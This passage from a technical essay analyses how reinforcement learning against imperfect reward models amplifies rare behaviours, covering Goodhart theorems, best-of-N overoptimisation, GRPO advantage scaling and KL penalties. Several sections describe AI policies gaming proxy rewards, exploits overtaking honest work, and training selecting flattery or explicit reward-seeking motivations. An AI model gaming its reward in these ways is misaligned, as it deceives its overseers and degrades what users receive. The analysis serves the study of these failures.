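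A more important restriction is that the law describes the height of the peak in quality, but not how far quality falls after it. In the theory, the ideal proxy gives an average score to every response it has no information about, so training doesn't push the policy towards those responses. Optimising harder therefore never does damage, and the gain just stops growing. A trained network extrapolates instead, and may give an unfamiliar response a very high score, so optimising harder can reduce quality.

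### When is it safe to optimise a proxy?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the strictest answer. It calls a pair of rewards unhackable if raising one never lowers the other. In its example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans each room or doesn't, because no choice of rooms then scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth one point less to the owner.

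Even the safer proxy can put policies in the wrong order when their behaviour is partly random. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and also cleans the bedroom one time in ten. Its average proxy reward and average true reward are both 1.1 points. Another policy always cleans the attic and the kitchen, which earns 1 point of proxy reward and 2 of true reward. The first policy therefore has the higher proxy reward but the lower true reward.

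Language models choose their words by chance, so the relevant case is the one that includes randomised policies. The general proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing. Policies with equal reward therefore lie on flat, parallel surfaces in the space of all policies. If two rewards rank policies differently, their surfaces cross, and near any crossing some changes of policy raise one reward and lower the other. Crossings also occur among policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy, so considering only those policies doesn't help. A useful proxy that differs from the true reward can be unhackable only if the policies form a restricted set, such as a finite list.

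Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest that future work should weigh each failure by the probability that training encounters it. For rare behaviours, the main question is how likely training is to encounter them.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask for less. Their proxy only has to correlate with the true reward on the responses that the starting model actually gives. Call that correlation r, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under the starting model. Then for any policy that uses only responses the starting model could have given,

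true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Here χ² measures drift. It is calculated by dividing each response's new probability by its old probability, averaging that ratio over the new policy's responses, and subtracting one.

Suppose the proxy is good, with r = 0.9. A policy that keeps only the better-scoring half of the starting model's responses doubles the probability of each response it keeps, so χ² = 1. If scores follow a normal distribution, its proxy gain is 0.80 standard deviations, and the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.40. If a policy instead always gives one particular response that the starting model gave once in 10,000 times, χ² = 9,999, and the formula guarantees nothing unless the proxy gain exceeds 44 standard deviations. That policy may still be an improvement, but a correlation measured on ordinary responses can't show it.

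In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting model's true reward was 16.37. Optimising the proxy without regularisation cut the true reward to 9.16, while optimising it with the best-tuned KL penalty raised the true reward to 16.81.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion about far more capable systems in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study an agent that knows its environment and finds the exact maximum of a fixed proxy for good outcomes. They give conditions under which almost any such proxy leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is harmless and an agent with suitably limited abilities does good. Current chatbots are far from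 finding exact maxima, so the result applies to them mainly as a limiting case.

### How a small average error hides a large one

Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 10 and is exactly right about almost all of them. The starting model's ordinary answers are spread evenly in quality between 0 and 9. One in 10,000 of its answers is of a different kind, which has a true quality of 0 but gets a score of 10.

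This reward model does very well by the usual measures. It is wrong by 10 points on one answer in 10,000, so its average error is 0.001 points, and it ranks 99.98 per cent of random pairs correctly. A test on 1,000 answers has a 90 per cent chance of including none of these worthless answers, in which case the reward model makes no mistakes.

Now let best-of-N choose the answers:

| N | Chance that the batch contains the worthless answer | Average score | Average true quality |
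|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 0.16% | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

True quality peaks near N = 100 and then collapses, while the score keeps rising. The reward model hasn't changed, but selection has moved the policy from answers that the reward model scores correctly to the one kind it scores incorrectly. Reinforcement learning can produce the same shift without drawing 10,000 answers at once, because rewarding the worthless answer a few times makes it more common in later batches.

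*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves how bad this can get. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error over the starting model's responses (0.1 in the example). A kind of response with probability q adds q times its squared error to ε², so its error can be as large as ε/√q. Best-of-N will probably sample such a response once N reaches about 1/q, so the loss can grow in proportion to ε√N. With ε = 0.1 and N = 10,000, this is 10 points, the full width of the scale.

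A smaller N avoids the rare errors but also misses rare good responses. Huang and colleagues show that no selection method can fully avoid this problem if it uses only samples from the starting model and the reward model's scores. In the worst case, any such method falls short of the policy it is meant to match by at least ¼√(Cε²), where C is the average factor by which that policy raises the probability of its own responses. C is larger when good responses are rarer under the starting model, so the reward model has to be more accurate.

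### How far do these results carry over to real training?

A gold model stands in for human judgement, but it also makes mistakes. In the riddle above, best-of-30,000 selected an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided training a policy directly on their "true" reward model because they found that strong optimisation could hack it too.

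The gold and proxy reward models may also share errors, since both are language models trained in similar ways. If both overrate confident answers, a policy that becomes more confident gets a higher gold score and appears to have improved. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up also leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want. Both problems suggest that synthetic experiments understate overoptimisation. The summarisation study used human judges and found the same rise and fall, so the pattern isn't an artefact of gold models.

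The theorems may overstate the harm. A worst-case proof constructs a reward model whose errors fall exactly where they do the most damage, and real errors may be smaller or less harmful. Huang and colleagues tested real reward models on mathematics and science questions with known answers, so they needed no gold model. They drew 8,192 answers to each question from a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and used each of four reward models to select one. On school mathematics problems, selecting with the weakest reward model made accuracy 5.6 per cent lower than the language model's own, while the three stronger ones raised it by 4.1, 12.1 and 13.1 per cent. With a good enough reward model, even very strong selection can therefore raise accuracy well above the policy's starting level.

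In theory, true quality can keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues show that this always happens, though quality rises more slowly than the score, if the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. If noise and quality have equal variance, half of each gain in score is a gain in true quality. The gold scores in their experiments did fall, so the proxies must have made errors of some other kind. Gao and colleagues attribute these mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes cases in which true quality keeps rising without limit even though its correlation with the proxy shrinks to zero. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that much depends on how often the proxy makes extremely large errors. The frequency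 of these errors also determines how much protection a KL penalty can offer.

Developers rarely know which of these cases they are in. They usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of answer pairs, and the evidence on whether that works is mixed. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its benchmark predicted best-of-N results well, but that reinforcement learning results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Their accuracy was only weakly related to the quality of the policies trained on them, whereas a score that also took the stated reasons into account correlated with policy quality at 0.92 to 0.96.

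Part of the explanation is that benchmarks, like audits, use a fixed set of answers, whereas training scores only the policy's own answers, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out. Testing on answers from the starting model would reduce that difference, but it would probably still miss the worthless answer in the example above, which appears once in 10,000 draws before training and may appear in most draws afterwards.

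## How does training turn a rare behaviour into a common one?

How long reinforcement learning takes to make a rare behaviour common depends on the behaviour's starting rate, its reward bonus and, to a surprising degree, the rule that turns rewards into updates. If a behaviour starts out a hundred times rarer, training takes about a hundred times longer to make it common under one textbook rule, but only twice as long under another.

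### The push on a single behaviour

Think of the policy as choosing among a few kinds of response to a prompt. Each kind i has a logit θᵢ, a number that training can raise or lower, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

πᵢ = e^(θᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(θⱼ)

If kind i earns rᵢ on average, the policy's average reward is J = Σⱼ πⱼrⱼ. A policy-gradient method changes each logit in proportion to its effect on J. Raising θᵢ slightly increases πᵢ at the rate πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and reduces every other πⱼ at the rate πᵢπⱼ. Adding up the effects on J gives

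∂J/∂θᵢ = πᵢ(rᵢ − J)

The term in brackets is the advantage, so the expected update to a response's logit is the response's probability times its advantage. A rare response gets only a small expected update, even if it scores very well, because the policy seldom samples it.

To follow one behaviour, give the policy a single logit θ for showing it, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If the behaviour earns a bonus Δ, the average response earns pΔ more than one without the behaviour. The behaviour's advantage is therefore Δ − pΔ = (1 − p)Δ, and

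dθ/dt = p(1 − p)Δ

Here t, the amount of training, is the number of updates times the learning rate. The formula assumes a constant bonus and no KL penalty.

### From one in 10,000 to one in two

The time to reach a rate of one half comes from integrating 1/(p(1 − p)Δ) from the starting logit up to zero:

T = (1/Δ) · [(1 − p0)/p0 − p0/(1 − p0) + 2 ln((1 − p0)/p0)]

For a rare behaviour the first term is by far the largest, so T is roughly 1/(p0Δ). With a bonus of 1, a behaviour that starts at 1 per cent takes 108 units of training, and one that starts at 0.01 per cent takes 10,017.

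The rise from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent takes half of that time, and the rise from 1 to 50 per cent takes only the last hundredth. A developer who reads a few dozen samples at regular intervals would probably see no sign of the behaviour for almost the whole run, and then see it quickly become common.

The natural gradient is a different rule. It measures the size of a step by how much the policy's distribution changes, instead of by how much the logits change. With one logit, this means dividing the ordinary gradient by p(1 − p), which leaves dθ/dt = Δ. The time to reach one half is then

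T = ln((1 − p0)/p0)/Δ

or 4.6 units from 1 per cent and 9.2 from 0.01 per cent. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the general version for softmax policies. Each update multiplies a response's probability by an exponential of its advantage and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The response's own probability does not slow its growth.

A unit of training differs between the two rules, so the times below can be compared within a column but not between columns.

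| Starting rate | Bonus | Time to one half, ordinary gradient | Time to one half, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 133 | 22 |
| 1% | 1 | 108 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 10,017 | 9.2 |

The top row is like a familiar bias, such as a slight preference for wordy answers, and the bottom row is like a rare habit that accidentally gets a large bonus. The familiar bias spreads about 75 times faster under the ordinary gradient, but the rare habit overtakes it under the natural gradient. So the choice of gradient determines whether training mostly amplifies weak, common biases or strong, rare ones.

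Language-model training follows neither rule exactly. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* notes that trust region policy optimisation, PPO's predecessor, behaves much like the natural gradient when its steps are small. But in practice PPO takes ordinary gradient steps, usually with Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. The real dependence on p0 may lie between 1/p0 and its logarithm.

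### What turns up in a batch

The formulas describe averages, but training uses a finite number of rollouts. A batch of 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each contains 8,192 rollouts. A behaviour with a rate of one in 1,000 appears about eight times per batch. One with a rate of one in a million appears about once in 120 batches, and training does not directly reinforce it in the others.

Large runs contain many batches. According to Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, the model Beam went through more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks on about 10,500 chips. That is equivalent to some 12,000 of these batches, enough for a one-in-a-million behaviour to appear about 100 times even if its rate never changed. (The count includes only prompts that could elicit the behaviour, so it would be lower for a habit that belongs to one kind of task.)

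A small bonus may not have a reliable effect if the behaviour appears only a few times. Scores for the same prompt differ for many other reasons, and GRPO rescales them to a standard deviation of 1. If the behaviour's bonus is a tenth of that, its average advantage over eight appearances is 0.1, give or take 0.35, so training pushes the behaviour down instead of up in about four batches out of ten. The bonus reaches twice the size of the noise after roughly 400 appearances. That takes about 49 batches at a rate of one in 1,000, and about 49,000 at one in a million, four times as many as Beam's whole run would include.

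A bonus of one standard deviation needs only about four appearances, which takes about 490 batches if the behaviour appears one time in a million. Very rare behaviours therefore need either a large bonus or good luck. Luck can be enough to start with, because a lucky early push makes the behaviour appear more often.

### How GRPO can magnify a tiny bonus

Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes this picture when rewards are nearly tied. Suppose that G rollouts for a prompt all earn the same reward, except that one of them shows the behaviour and earns Δ more. The group's average rises by Δ/G, which leaves that rollout Δ(G − 1)/G above it. The standard deviation is Δ√(G − 1)/G. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works out the same quantities for rewards of 0 and 1. Dividing one by the other gives

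advantage = √(G − 1)

The bonus has cancelled out. In a group of 16, the odd rollout gets an advantage of 3.87 whether its bonus was 10 points or a hundredth of a point, and each of the others gets −0.26. (Some implementations compute the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does, which makes it 3.75. Many also add a small constant to the standard deviation, so an infinitesimal bonus is not magnified in full.)

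Exact ties are unusual with a learned reward model, because its scores vary from answer to answer. Any variation that has nothing to do with the behaviour makes the denominator larger. For a bonus of 0.1 in a group of 16, the odd rollout's average advantage is roughly:

| Standard deviation of the other variation | Advantage of the odd rollout |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 |
| 0.01 | 3.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 |
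| 1 | 0.09 |

With ordinary variation in the scores, the advantage is about the size of the bonus measured in standard deviations, and the effect is modest. Near-ties are more likely when an AI judge gives whole-number marks, since fifteen answers can easily get an 8 while the sixteenth gets a 9. They can also arise when a test suite supplies most of the reward and a learned model adds a little for style. If all 16 programs pass the tests, only the style score distinguishes them. For the same reason, a bonus that hardly mattered early in a run can matter a lot later, when the policy is consistently good at the main task and the other variation in scores has shrunk.

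*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pre-training, describes this as a bias towards prompts that are almost decided. A group that splits seven to one gets larger advantages than a group that splits evenly, though the even split is more informative. The variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation and uses the raw difference from the group's average. When one response earns a bonus of 0.1 and the other 15 tie, this reduces its advantage from 3.87 to 0.094, a factor of 41.

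The division also changes how long a rare behaviour takes to become common. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with rewards of 0 and 1 and very large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the success rate p, while GRPO maximises the arcsine of √p, which rises steeply when p is near zero. If the behaviour is the only thing that affects the reward, the push on its logit becomes √(p(1 − p)), and the time to go from a starting rate p0 to one half is about 2/√p0. This is about 20 units of time from 1 per cent and 200 from 0.01 per cent, compared with 108 and 10,017 under the ordinary gradient.

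Groups of 16 are too small to get the full effect. When the behaviour's rate is one in 10,000, more than 99.8 per cent of these groups don't contain it. The push is then about √15 · p, and the rate takes about 2,600 units to reach one half. Without the division, it would take about 100,000 units with a bonus of 0.1.

An advantage of 3.87 therefore reflects the size of the group and is a poor measure of how good the response was. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the group-relative advantage is a biased estimate of the true advantage among groups that contain both successes and failures, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it. A larger advantage also does not always help training. *Save Your Saturated Data* shows that adding more artificial failures to a group of successes keeps increasing the advantage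 of each success, but does not find that the larger advantage improves performance.

### When behaviours compete

A policy can usually earn a high reward in several ways. As one of them becomes more common, it raises the average reward, which the others must exceed to spread. Researchers at Geodesic, an AI safety group, explored this in 2026 with toy models of a softmax policy with three possible actions.

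In the simplest case, two actions earn the same high reward and a third earns less. Whichever of the two good actions starts out more likely comes to dominate. Both have the same advantage A, so the gap between their logits changes at the rate (π₁ − π₂)A, where π₁ and π₂ are their probabilities. This rate is positive whenever the first action is ahead, so its lead keeps growing. For example, suppose the two good actions start at 2 and 1 per cent and the poor one at 97. By the time the poor action has fallen to 1 per cent, the first good action is at 97 per cent and the second is at 2. The ratio between the good actions has grown from two to one to almost fifty to one, even though they earn the same reward.

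This result depends on the update rule. Under the natural gradient, both logits would rise equally fast and the lead would stay at two to one. Geodesic similarly caution that the exact dynamics depend on their softmax parameterisation, and that the toy models do not prove that language models behave the same way.

Chance can decide which action training favours when neither starts with a lead. Geodesic simulated runs that began from the same symmetrical start and sampled a finite number of actions per step. Different runs settled on different actions, and the differences were larger with small batches and a high learning rate. If language models behave similarly, two training runs with the same starting model and reward model could produce different habits, and a developer who saw a habit in one of them couldn't be sure that the reward model scores it higher than the alternatives.

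Their other main case has unequal rewards. Honest work succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and earns 0.8 on average, while an exploit always succeeds and earns 1.0. If the two start out equally likely, the policy learns the exploit. If the exploit starts out much rarer, the policy learns honest work first, because honest work's higher probability outweighs its slightly smaller advantage. But the exploit's advantage is still positive when honest work is universal, so with enough training the exploit takes over.

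The exploit can take a very long time to overtake honest work. If honest work starts at 10 per cent, the exploit at 1 per cent and failure at 89 per cent, training with the ordinary gradient brings honest work to 90 per cent after about 18 units. The exploit then shrinks to about 0.3 per cent, because honest work is still gaining on it, and overtakes honest work only after roughly 2,000 units. In an evaluation at 100 or 500 units, training would appear to have almost eliminated the exploit. Under the natural gradient, the exploit's logit gains 0.2 per unit on honest work's logit, so the exploit catches up after 11.5 units.

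Sampling makes it harder to predict whether a run will learn the exploit. Geodesic found that some runs discovered the exploit early and learned it, even from starting points where the average dynamics lead to honest work for a given length of training. A low starting rate of the exploit reduced this risk but didn't remove it.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an earlier theoretical example of the same kind of trap. The policy starts with a 94 per cent chance of choosing the worst of three actions. If the best action starts at 5 per cent and the second-best at 1 per cent, the policy is close to optimal within 100 iterations. With those two probabilities swapped, it first moves towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

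Training can be much slower on problems that take several decisions. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of decisions in which the best action's logit keeps falling early in training. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that progress stalls when the probability of the best action is too close to zero. It contrasts this with the natural gradient, whose convergence guarantee does not depend on the number of states or actions.

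These papers treat slow escape as a defect to fix because the rare action in their examples is the good one. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, weight each term of the gradient by the product of the action's advantage and its surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability), so that rare successes count for more. They prove that, in a limiting case, the time to escape from a bad starting point grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio. If the reward comes from a biased model, however, the highest-scoring rare action may be an exploit, and the method would then learn that exploit faster too.

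### Testing the formula on real training runs

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict how behaviours change. It gives the gain in a behaviour's log-weight from one batch under GRPO as

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where π is the fraction of rollouts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. (Here Δθ means a change in θ and has nothing to do with the reward bonus.) This is probability times advantage again. Beam's developers fitted the constant on a single run and used the formula to predict, from the fine-tuned model alone, how much each component of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. They did better than a forecast based only on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

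A correlation of 0.79 accounts for about 62 per cent of the variation, which is impressive for a formula with one fitted constant. It is weaker evidence about rare behaviours, because a component of the reward can combine many behaviours, and the common ones probably contribute most of the gain. The formula also predicts better than pass@k, but that doesn't show that the ordinary gradient describes training better than the natural gradient, which would leave π out of the formula. Testing that would require behaviours with similar advantages and very different starting rates.

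The report also found that a model's behaviour after supervised fine-tuning predicts its later alignment-relevant behaviour, but that reinforcement learning can greatly change how common these behaviours are. The formula is consistent with both results because the outcome depends on a behaviour's prevalence as well as its advantage.

*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* also supports the idea that training mainly changes how often a policy uses methods it already has. It found that the success rate of each reasoning pattern stayed fairly stable during training while the mix of patterns changed. A constant Δ is therefore a reasonable approximation for reasoning on tasks with known answers, but it may be less accurate for a learned reward model, which has to extrapolate as the policy changes.

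Even an accurate measurement of the pressure on a behaviour doesn't reveal what causes it. For a small step under the natural gradient, a behaviour's rate changes in proportion to the covariance, across rollouts, between showing the behaviour and earning reward. Anyone with a batch of scored rollouts can compute this covariance, but it can be positive even if the behaviour itself earns no reward. Suppose answers containing "notably" score 0.3 points higher only because well-informed answers use the word more often. Training then makes the word more common along with the well-informed answers. Once every answer is well informed, with or without the word, the pressure disappears, but nothing brings the word back down to its old rate. A developer who attributed the increase to a reward model's bias towards "notably" would be trying to fix the wrong problem.

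Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, verified the framework on several training pipelines and models. They want to find the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can remove those pressures instead of suppressing the resulting behaviour. They also want measurements that can test the mostly qualitative arguments about how traits spread.

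### Behaviours that share parameters

The biggest simplification in the calculations above is that each behaviour has its own logit. A language model computes all its logits from the same parameters, so an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probability of many others.

Suppose that 1 per cent of a policy's explanations compare something to an animal, and 1 per cent of those comparisons involve an otter, so otters appear in one explanation in 10,000. The reward model gives a bonus of 1 for any animal comparison and nothing extra for otters. If otters had a separate logit, they would need about 10,000 units of training before their rate rose noticeably, and they would be competing with all the more common animals. But if the network has a single internal feature for comparing things to animals, the rate of animal comparisons reaches 50 per cent after 108 units. Otter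 comparisons become fifty times more common as a result, rising from 0.01 to 0.5 per cent of explanations, even if no rollout had yet contained one.

Sharing can also hold a behaviour back. If the reward model dislikes playfulness in most answers, training may reduce every playful habit, including one that would have earned a bonus. The starting rate that matters may therefore be that of a broader family of behaviours, and it is hard to tell in advance where the network draws the boundaries of that family. (Whether a habit also carries over to prompts that never rewarded it is a further question about the same parameters.)

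Theorems about separate logits may still be a useful guide to networks with shared parameters. Mei and Osband's theory has a counterexample that limits its scope, but their modified gradient still recovered from bad starting points faster than the ordinary one when they trained a small network with shared parameters to classify handwritten digits. That task has only ten possible answers, though, and a language model has far more ways to generalise from a rewarded response.

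### Selecting what produces the behaviour

If training can strengthen a general feature, it can also strengthen whatever inside the model leads to the rewarded behaviour. In the behavioural selection model, an informal theory of how AI systems acquire their motivations, a pattern of computation gains influence over a system's behaviour to the extent that it causes actions that lead training to reinforce it. Several patterns may earn the same reward. For example, a policy could flatter users because it has learned a fixed phrase, because it tries to please people or because it reasons about what will score well. Which of these grows depends on how likely each was to begin with and on early luck, as with Geodesic's two equally rewarded actions.

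*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which motivations the reward is applied to. A developer could therefore influence the result of training by changing what the policy tries, without changing the reward.

Unlike a narrow habit, a general pattern of behaviour can be reinforced by many tasks at once. *Physics of RL* studies this in a toy model of reward-seeking, meaning reasoning explicitly about how to obtain reward. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it wins out, and the boundary is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. Probability times advantage roughly explains why. A habit that works in one environment is reinforced only there, whereas a pattern that works in 100 environments is reinforced in all of them, which can make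 up for a starting rate about 100 times lower. This assumes that updates from one environment carry over to the others. As a comment on *Physics of RL* points out, the toy model also allows for "learnability", meaning that some motivations may spread because they improve their reward quickly, even if they are ineffective at first.

Two patterns that produce the same behaviour in training may produce different behaviour elsewhere. Geodesic modelled a policy with an ineffective pattern, an aligned one and a misaligned one. The last two succeeded equally often on the training tasks, but the misaligned pattern behaved differently on other tasks. Geodesic ran the model three times, starting with different shares of the aligned and misaligned patterns. The learning curves were identical on the training tasks, but only the run that started with more of the aligned pattern did well on the other tasks.

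## How far does a penalty for drifting from the starting model hold a rare behaviour back?

The calculations above left out the KL penalty, which subtracts β from the reward for every nat of drift from the starting model. With the penalty, training has a definite optimum, and a formula gives the rate of any behaviour there. The penalty holds rare behaviours back, but the reward bonus needed to overcome it grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. A behaviour that starts out a hundred times rarer needs a bonus only 4.6β larger to become equally common.

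### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the policy maximises

Σ π(y)r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

where the sums cover all responses y and the probabilities π(y) must add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard way to handle such a constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

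r(y) − β[ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every response, ln π(y) must equal ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the optimum

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. However high its reward, a response with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

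Dividing one response's probability by another's removes Z. *GARDO* (2025), a paper about image generators, uses this ratio to explain reward hacking: a worse output gains on a better one whenever the proxy scores it higher. The same step works for a behaviour. If responses that show it have the same spread of scores as the others, but shifted up by Δ, then

p/(1 − p) = p0/(1 − p0) · e^(Δ/β)

The bonus therefore multiplies the behaviour's odds by e^(Δ/β), with these results:

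| Δ/β | Odds multiplied by | Final rate from 1% | Final rate from 1 in 10,000 | Final rate from 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 1.5% | 0.015% |
| 9.2 | 9,900 | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 12 | 163,000 | 99.9% | 94% | 14% |

Only the ratio Δ/β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trained with β set to 0.1, 0.5 and 1. At β = 0.1, the penalty keeps a rare behaviour rare only if the bonus is small. A bonus of 0.1, roughly what Juzek and Ward's raters would have given to wordier abstracts, multiplies the odds by only 2.7. A bonus of 0.92, like the one given accidentally to "notably" in the earlier example, takes a behaviour from one in 10,000 to about one in two.

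Shapira and colleagues write that amplification effectively disappears when the starting model almost never shows a behaviour, because the change in its rate is proportional to p0(1 − p0). That is a good approximation when Δ/β is small, but their formula also has a factor that grows exponentially with Δ/β. In the bottom row of the table, this factor is large enough to offset a starting rate of one in 10,000.

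Their exact formula compares the average of e^(r/β) among responses with and without the behaviour, so the variation in scores matters as well as their average. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores with the same average, but the standard deviation is 1 for responses with the behaviour and 0.5 for the rest. The behaviour's odds then rise by a factor of 4.5 at β = 0.5 and by a factor of about 400 at β = 0.25. A rare behaviour can therefore become more common even if its average score is no higher, provided its scores vary more, as they may well do when the reward model has to extrapolate.

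### The price of a rare behaviour

To show a behaviour every time with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, a model must keep the starting model's responses that show it, in their original proportions, and drop all the others. If the behaviour starts with probability p0, each remaining response becomes 1/p0 times as likely, so the KL divergence is ln(1/p0). That is 9.2 nats for a behaviour that starts at one in 10,000 responses and 13.8 nats for one that starts at one in a million.

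Making it merely common costs much less. The smallest divergence that raises a behaviour's rate from p0 to p is

p ln(p/p0) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p0))

Raising a behaviour's probability from one in a million to one in 100 requires a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, and raising it to one in ten requires 1.1. A developer who monitors only the KL divergence could easily miss a behaviour that has become 10,000 times more common. The reported figure is also usually an average over prompts, so a behaviour that goes from one in 10,000 to certain on 5 per cent of the prompts adds 0.46 nats to that average.

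Researchers do study drifts of 9 nats or more. In the scaling experiments by Gao and colleagues, best-of-N went up to about 10 nats, and reinforcement learning drifted further. Small changes also add up over a long response. Shifting an even choice between two tokens to 65–35 adds 0.046 nats, so 200 such shifts add about 9 nats, as much as making a one-in-10,000 behaviour certain. Developers of commercial assistants seldom publish the final KL divergence of their runs, so it is hard to say how much drift a typical production run allows.

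Some developers adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. With a target of 6 nats, if all the divergence came from making one behaviour more common, its rate could rise from one in 10,000 to 72 per cent, or from one in a million to 48 per cent. In a real run, much of the divergence would come from other changes, such as following instructions better.

### Best-of-N has a lower ceiling

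Best-of-N can return a behaviour only if at least one of the N samples shows it, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − p0)^N

Best-of-N can reach at most this rate, and only if responses with the behaviour always beat those without it. Even then, raising the rate from one in 10,000 to one half takes about 6,900 samples per prompt.

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N comes from ranking the starting model's responses by score. Let u be the fraction of responses that score no higher than a given one. If there are no ties, choosing the best of N multiplies that response's probability by N·u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives

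KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence and not always its exact value. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As N grows, best-of-N picks that one almost every time, and the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing. For long responses, each with a tiny probability, the formula is nearly exact as long as the N samples are very unlikely to include repeats.

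The next table compares best-of-N with a policy that drifts the same number of nats from the starting model but changes only the frequency of one behaviour, which starts at one in 10,000.

| N | KL bound (nats) | Highest rate under best-of-N | Highest rate for the same nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.16% | 26% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 9.5% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 63% | 92% |

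The gap is large because best-of-N can't make any response more than N times as likely. Most of its divergence comes from selecting ordinary high-scoring responses. Best-of-16 can therefore look safe even if reinforcement learning against the same reward model would make a rare behaviour common.

Repeated selection removes this protection. Suppose a developer trains the policy to imitate its own best-of-16 choices perfectly, then draws 16 new samples from the trained policy and repeats the process. Two rounds are equivalent to best-of-256, and four rounds to best-of-65,536. If the reward model always ranks the rare behaviour first, the behaviour's rate rises from one in 10,000 to 34 per cent after three rounds and 99.9 per cent after four, provided the first round covers enough prompts for the behaviour to appear.

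### How close does a finite run get to the optimum?

The tilt formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion with a sufficiently flexible policy. Shapira and colleagues say that PPO and similar algorithms approximate it only near convergence. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows that if training stops short, the policy's objective is below the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from the optimum.

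A training run could come very close to the maximum of its penalised objective while a rare behaviour is still far from its optimal rate. Suppose the optimum raises a behaviour from one in 10,000 to one half. A policy that stays at the starting model falls short of the maximum by only 0.69β, or 0.07 points of reward at β = 0.1.

The single-logit model from the previous section shows how long the journey takes. With the penalty, the ordinary gradient becomes

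dθ/dt = p(1 − p)[Δ − β(θ − θ₀)]

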